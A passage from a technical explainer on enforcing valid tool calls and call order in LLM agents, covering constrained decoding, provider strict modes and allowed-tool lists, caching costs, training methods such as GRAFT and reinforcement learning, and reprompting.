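where $L$ is now the length of the text. In the example, `FindFlight` has an original probability of 0.3 and `GetAirports` 0.2, so the decoder chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. The decoder applies this rule in each of the model's rounds of revision. Every round therefore produces a valid text with the right relative probabilities for that round, although this doesn't make the distribution over the whole process exact.

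The set $C$ has far too many texts to list, so a finite-state machine represents it. The obvious way to draw a text is to follow the machine from the first position to the last, which takes 256 steps for 256 tokens. Each step requires little computation, and the GPU is idle most of the time.

The faster version first chooses which state the machine will be in halfway through the text. If the machine starts in state $a$ and ends in state $b$, the decoder chooses the middle state $m$ with probability

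$$\Pr(m)\propto W_1(a,m)\,W_2(m,b)$$

where $W_1$ is the total probability of all the first halves that take the machine from $a$ to $m$, and $W_2$ is the total for all the second halves that take it from $m$ to $b$.

Once the middle state is fixed, the two halves are independent, so the GPU can split both again in parallel. Eight rounds of halving are enough for 256 tokens. This method requires more total arithmetic, but the GPU can do it efficiently in large blocks.

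Dang and Ermon compared both versions on 200 BFCL requests, using the diffusion model Dream-7B and one A6000 GPU.

| Method | Correct calls | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 67.5% | 24.3 seconds |
| Constraint, one position at a time | 78.5% | 51.9 seconds |
| Constraint, by halving | 79.2% | 25.4 seconds |

The faster version increased the time by 4% and accuracy by almost 12 percentage points. When the GPU processed four requests together, the model generated about 7% fewer tokens per second than without the constraint.

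The constraint could even save time overall by letting a diffusion model use fewer rounds of revision. Fewer rounds make the model faster but less accurate. On simple BFCL requests, accuracy dropped sharply without the constraint when the rounds were cut from 256 to 16, but much less with it.

The method works only for rules that a finite-state machine can express, which excludes brackets nested to arbitrary depth. The machines for tool calls had about 1,000 states. The constraint covers the names and formats of tool calls, and the researchers didn't test rules about the order of calls.

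### Guarantees and measured costs

The figures below come from different models, tasks and hardware, so they show the scale of each cost but don't rank the methods.

| Method | What it guarantees | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| GreatGramma | The text follows the grammar, if the software is correct | 25–261 seconds of preparation, then 5–32 milliseconds per token |
| FLAP | Nothing, because its constraints are soft | 14–29 times the time of greedy decoding |
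| Speculative lookahead | Nothing, for the same reason | 1.2–4.3 times the estimated cost of greedy decoding |
| Agent-C | Every call follows the stated rules | 44% more time per ordinary task and 3% more GPU memory |
| SchemaFill | The same text as greedy decoding, whether or not the call is valid | 73–75% less time than greedy decoding |
| Dang and Ermon's faster decoder | Every call uses a listed tool and the right format | 4% more time per request |

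## What can developers use today, and when is training or checking better?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let developers control which tools a model can call and, to varying degrees, how it writes the arguments. Open software for running downloadable models offers similar controls. None of the settings in these companies' guides requires one tool to run before another, so developers have to enforce the order in their own programs. Training makes a good plan more likely, but a developer who needs a guarantee still has to restrict or check the calls.

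### Strict modes

OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers turn on a strict mode for each tool. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the tool's arguments and their data types. Anthropic compiles the schema into a grammar and uses it to mask tokens as its model, Claude, writes. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Strict tool use*, every call then names an available tool and has arguments that follow the schema. OpenAI makes a similar promise about arguments and recommends always using strict mode.

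Anthropic gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers as a whole number. Without strict mode, Claude might write "two". Strict mode guarantees only the whole number that the schema requires, so Claude could still write 3, and Anthropic overstates the guarantee when it says the response "always contains `passengers: 2`".

Anthropic also tells developers that they don't need to validate calls and retry, but its *Structured outputs* lists several exceptions. Claude may refuse a request for safety reasons, or reach the length limit partway through a call. It may also change the capitalization of a value from a fixed list. A program that requires an exact match could then fail, even though the value is otherwise correct.

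Anthropic also limits the size of the grammar. A request can include up to 20 strict tools, with at most 24 optional arguments in total. The restaurant and ride domain in the FLAP test has 22 tools, so at least two could not use strict mode. Schemas can't set a minimum or maximum for a number, which is presumably why Anthropic's sample flight search lists every permitted number of passengers from 1 to 10. The first request with a new schema takes longer because Anthropic has to compile the schema.

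OpenAI's strict mode requires schemas to mark every argument as required and forbid extra ones, so an optional argument has to accept the empty value `null`. If a developer doesn't choose a mode, OpenAI's Responses interface uses strict mode when it can convert the schema. Otherwise it makes a "best effort" with no guarantee, and the response shows `strict: false`. The Chat Completions interface uses best effort by default. Strict mode turns off when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn.

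The modes in Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* reference include `ANY`, in which the model must call a function, and `VALIDATED`, in which it can call a function or write ordinary text. In `ANY` mode, the developer can limit the model to a list of function names. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar `any` setting, which guarantees a valid call when combined with strict mode. Because `ANY` and `any` both force the model to call a tool, they are risky when there may be no suitable tool for the request.

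Google's limits on schemas are less clear. Arun_Mani reported in a post on Google's developer forum, *Please document allowed schema complexity*, that the Gemini API rejected a schema that the OpenAI and Grok APIs accepted. He or she asked Google to publish the limit.

### Structural tags

Developers who run an open-weight model themselves can use structural tags, which are rules for marked sections of the model's output. The model can write freely until it opens a tool call, and must then follow the call's format and schema until the closing marker. The XGrammar decoder enforces these rules by masking tokens.

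NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)* explains how Dynamo, the company's serving software, uses structural tags, which are on by default for most configurations. A tag can also limit the model to one call per turn or prevent it from calling any tool.

Whether the guarantee holds depends on the combination of software. Dynamo builds tags only for the tool-call formats it supports. For other formats, it accepts the request but falls back to best effort. TensorRT-LLM, one of the engines that can run the model, ignores the tags by default. If Dynamo can't safely express part of a schema, it relaxes the constraint on that part. So a developer could believe that calls are constrained when they aren't. A simple test is to ask the model for a call that breaks the schema and see whether it can write one.

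### What these settings leave out

Strict modes and structural tags constrain each call separately. A schema for `OrderTrip` can require a trip ID, but it can't require the ID to come from `CreateTrip`. *Combine Built-in Tools and Function Calling in the Gemini Interactions API* (Schmid, 2026) describes Gemini as selecting which tools to call and in what order.

Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* explains that the developer's own program executes calls to the developer's functions. The program can therefore refuse a call that comes too early.

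Better tool design can also prevent some errors in call order. OpenAI recommends combining functions that always run in sequence. The flight agent's `FindFlight`, for example, could accept city names and look up the airport codes itself, so the model could no longer skip `GetAirports`. OpenAI also advises against making the model write values that the program already knows. `OrderTrip` could take no arguments and use the trip ID returned by `CreateTrip`, or fail if there isn't one.

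OpenAI also lets developers supply their own grammar for the input of a custom tool, which could constrain the order of a plan written in advance. If that input were the whole flight-booking plan, the grammar could allow only the 15 orders that respect the dependency graph. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention this use, and it warns that the interface may reject complex grammars. The method also wouldn't suit an agent that has to react to the result of each call.

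### Changing the permitted tools at each turn

An agent that acts as it plans needs a new set of permitted tools after each call. If the model is open-weight, a developer can mask tool names directly. Developers can't apply their own mask to a closed model because they can't change its token probabilities, but their program can work out the permitted set and tell the provider which tools the model may use in its next response.

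The simplest way is to include only the permitted tools in the request. After `GetAirports`, for example, the request leaves out `CreateTrip` and `OrderTrip`. This works even if the model makes several calls at once, because every tool in the request already has its prerequisites met. The model could still call `CreateTrip` twice after a single confirmation, but the developer can prevent this by allowing only one call per response.

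#### The cost of a changing list

The main drawback of changing the tool definitions between requests is the loss of cached prompts. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its work on that text, which makes the request cheaper and faster. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes caches that last five minutes or an hour. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, the tool definitions come before the developer's instructions and the conversation, so changing them invalidates the entire cache. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, puts content that rarely changes, including the tool definitions, at the start of each request.

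Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much extra processing an agent needs when its tools change at every turn, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the tools and instructions take up 5,000 tokens, each call and its result add 500, and the agent makes six requests. If the list of tools stays the same, the model processes 7,500 new tokens in total and reads the rest from the cache. If the list changes every time, the model processes 37,500 tokens, five times as many. The real difference would be smaller, since a shorter list takes up fewer tokens.

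Changing the set of tools can also force Anthropic to compile a new grammar. Anthropic keeps each compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so the compilation delay should mainly affect the first customers to reach each stage of a plan.

#### Keeping the full list in the prompt

OpenAI recommends its `allowed_tools` setting for restricting tools without losing the savings from caching. The prompt keeps the full list of tools, and the developer names the ones the model may call in a given response. Google's list of allowed function names could serve the same purpose.

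Anthropic's caching guide mentions no such list. A developer can have Claude load additional tools during a conversation without losing the cache, but Claude finds them by searching, so loading them this way doesn't impose an order. If only one tool is permitted, the developer can force Claude to call it. Changing this setting invalidates the cached conversation but not the cached tools and instructions.

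NVIDIA warns that when the prompt lists tools but the decoder bans all calls, the model may produce awkward phrasing and fragments of tool calls. Blocking only some of the listed tools could have a similar effect, and could also lead to the shared-prefix problem described earlier. A developer could reduce both risks by adding a short message at the end of the conversation that lists the tools available now. This leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the cache still works.

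### Training on the dependency graph

GRAFT, the method of Gao and colleagues, builds a particular set of tools into the model. Each tool becomes a single new token, and a plan is a sequence of these tokens without arguments. Training has four stages:

1. The model learns which tool fits each subtask, such as extracting the audio from a video.
2. It learns from paths through the dependency graph which tools can follow each other.
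3. It learns to write a whole plan from the user's request, using examples of correct plans.
4. It writes its own plans, and a second copy of the model, which can see the subtasks and the correct plan, guides its choice at each step. This prepares the model to continue after its own mistakes.

GRAFT invented no tools in a test with Llama 3.2 3B. This result comes from a constraint as well as training, because the decoder lets the model write only tool tokens. No similar constraint enforces the order of the tools. GRAFT's low share of permitted moves on ToolBench, reported earlier, is hard to interpret because it is lower than the share of plans that were exactly right. Some of the correct plans may include moves the graph doesn't permit or contain only one tool.

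Training on the graph made a modest difference. With Llama 3.2 3B, GRAFT wrote exactly the right plan for 62.4% of HuggingFace tasks and 74.8% of Multimedia tasks. Leaving out the second stage lowered each figure by about two percentage points. The share of permitted moves fell from 99% to 96% on HuggingFace and 94% on Multimedia. Leaving out the guidance in the fourth stage caused a larger drop in accuracy.

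Once trained, the model needs only the user's request in the prompt, not tool descriptions. But each set of tools needed its own training, with about 1,800 to 2,400 examples of correct plans. A developer could remove a tool by blocking its token, but to add one they would have to create a token and train the model to use it. Gao and colleagues didn't test either change. With a trie or a strict mode, developers can change the tools without retraining the model.

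### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to teach models to make travel arrangements with 40 Booking.com functions. The researchers saved more than 100,000 real responses from these functions so that the same call always returned the same result during training.

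Half of the reward depended on whether each call had the right name and arguments and ran successfully. The other half depended on order:

$$R_{\text{order}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[i\text{ was called}]\prod_{j\to i}\mathbf 1[j\text{ came before }i]$$

Here $n$ is the number of calls in the correct plan, and the product covers every call $j$ whose output is needed by call $i$. Suppose the flight-booking agent skips `GetAirports` but makes the other five calls in order. It gets no credit for `GetAirports` or for `FindFlight`, which needs the airport code, so it scores 4/6. If only perfect plans earned a reward, it would score zero, and the model would get no signal that the other four calls were in order.

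The researchers tested the models on 1,000 requests from ComplexFuncBench. The table shows the share of turns that each model completed correctly before its first mistake. A turn can contain one call or several parallel ones.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 13.4% |
| Correct examples | 32.6% | 11.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| Correct examples, then reinforcement learning | 31.1% | 27.1% |

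Reinforcement learning almost doubled the weaker model's score but barely helped the stronger one. With ten practice tasks per type of plan instead of three, Qwen3-8B fell to 30.2%, below its score without training. It scored much higher, 52.1% compared with 37.5%, when trained and tested on the same 100 requests, but that is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

The comparison of the reward's two halves seems to use those same 100 requests. Rewarding only order left the score at 37.5%, and rewarding only individual calls lowered it to 32.2%. A model can learn to make calls in the right order with the wrong arguments, or to make good calls without completing the plan.

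The training also helped with some unfamiliar tools. Unlike GRAFT, the model gets tool descriptions in its prompt, so a developer doesn't have to retrain it for every new tool. On BFCL, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 10.5% on web searches and from 17.4% to 21.7% on tasks that involved storing and retrieving information, but these scores are still low. On ComplexFuncBench requests that combined several areas of travel, the trained model scored slightly lower than the original, at 25.9% versus 27.6%.

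### Rejecting a finished call

In reprompting, a program checks a finished call and prompts the model for another if the call breaks a rule. This works with any model, and the check can use earlier results and stored data, which the providers' settings cannot.

Checking each call and retrying the invalid ones takes little extra computation if the model seldom breaks the rules. If each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, the model needs $1/(1-p)$ attempts on average, which is 1.05 if 5% fail and two if half fail. Discarding bad calls also avoids the distortion that a mask causes.

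A model may fail to correct its mistake, as o3 usually did in the CCTU benchmark. Backtracking wastes less text but requires an open-weight model.

### Choosing an approach

| Situation | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| The model is available only through a provider | Strict mode for the arguments, an allowed list for the order, and a check before each call runs |
| The developer runs the model | Custom masks and backtracking, with training as an option |
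| The tools change often | Constraints that a program builds from the current list |
| The tools are stable and the developer has many correct plans | Training on those tools, as in GRAFT |
| A violation would be costly or hard to undo | A hard constraint or a check in the program that executes the call |
| A violation would be easy to undo | Clear instructions and an error message that lets the model try again |
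| The developer can write the rule exactly | A mask if the rule depends only on tool names, or a check if it depends on arguments or results |
| The rule requires judgment | Training, soft scores or human approval |

Many agents will need more than one of these. For a flight-booking agent that uses a closed model, the developer could use strict mode for every tool and update the list of allowed tools after each call. Before `OrderTrip` runs, the program could also check that the user has confirmed this trip and its price. But if the agent often calls `FindRentalCar` for people who want a flight, these rules won't help, and the developer should improve the tool descriptions or train the model.
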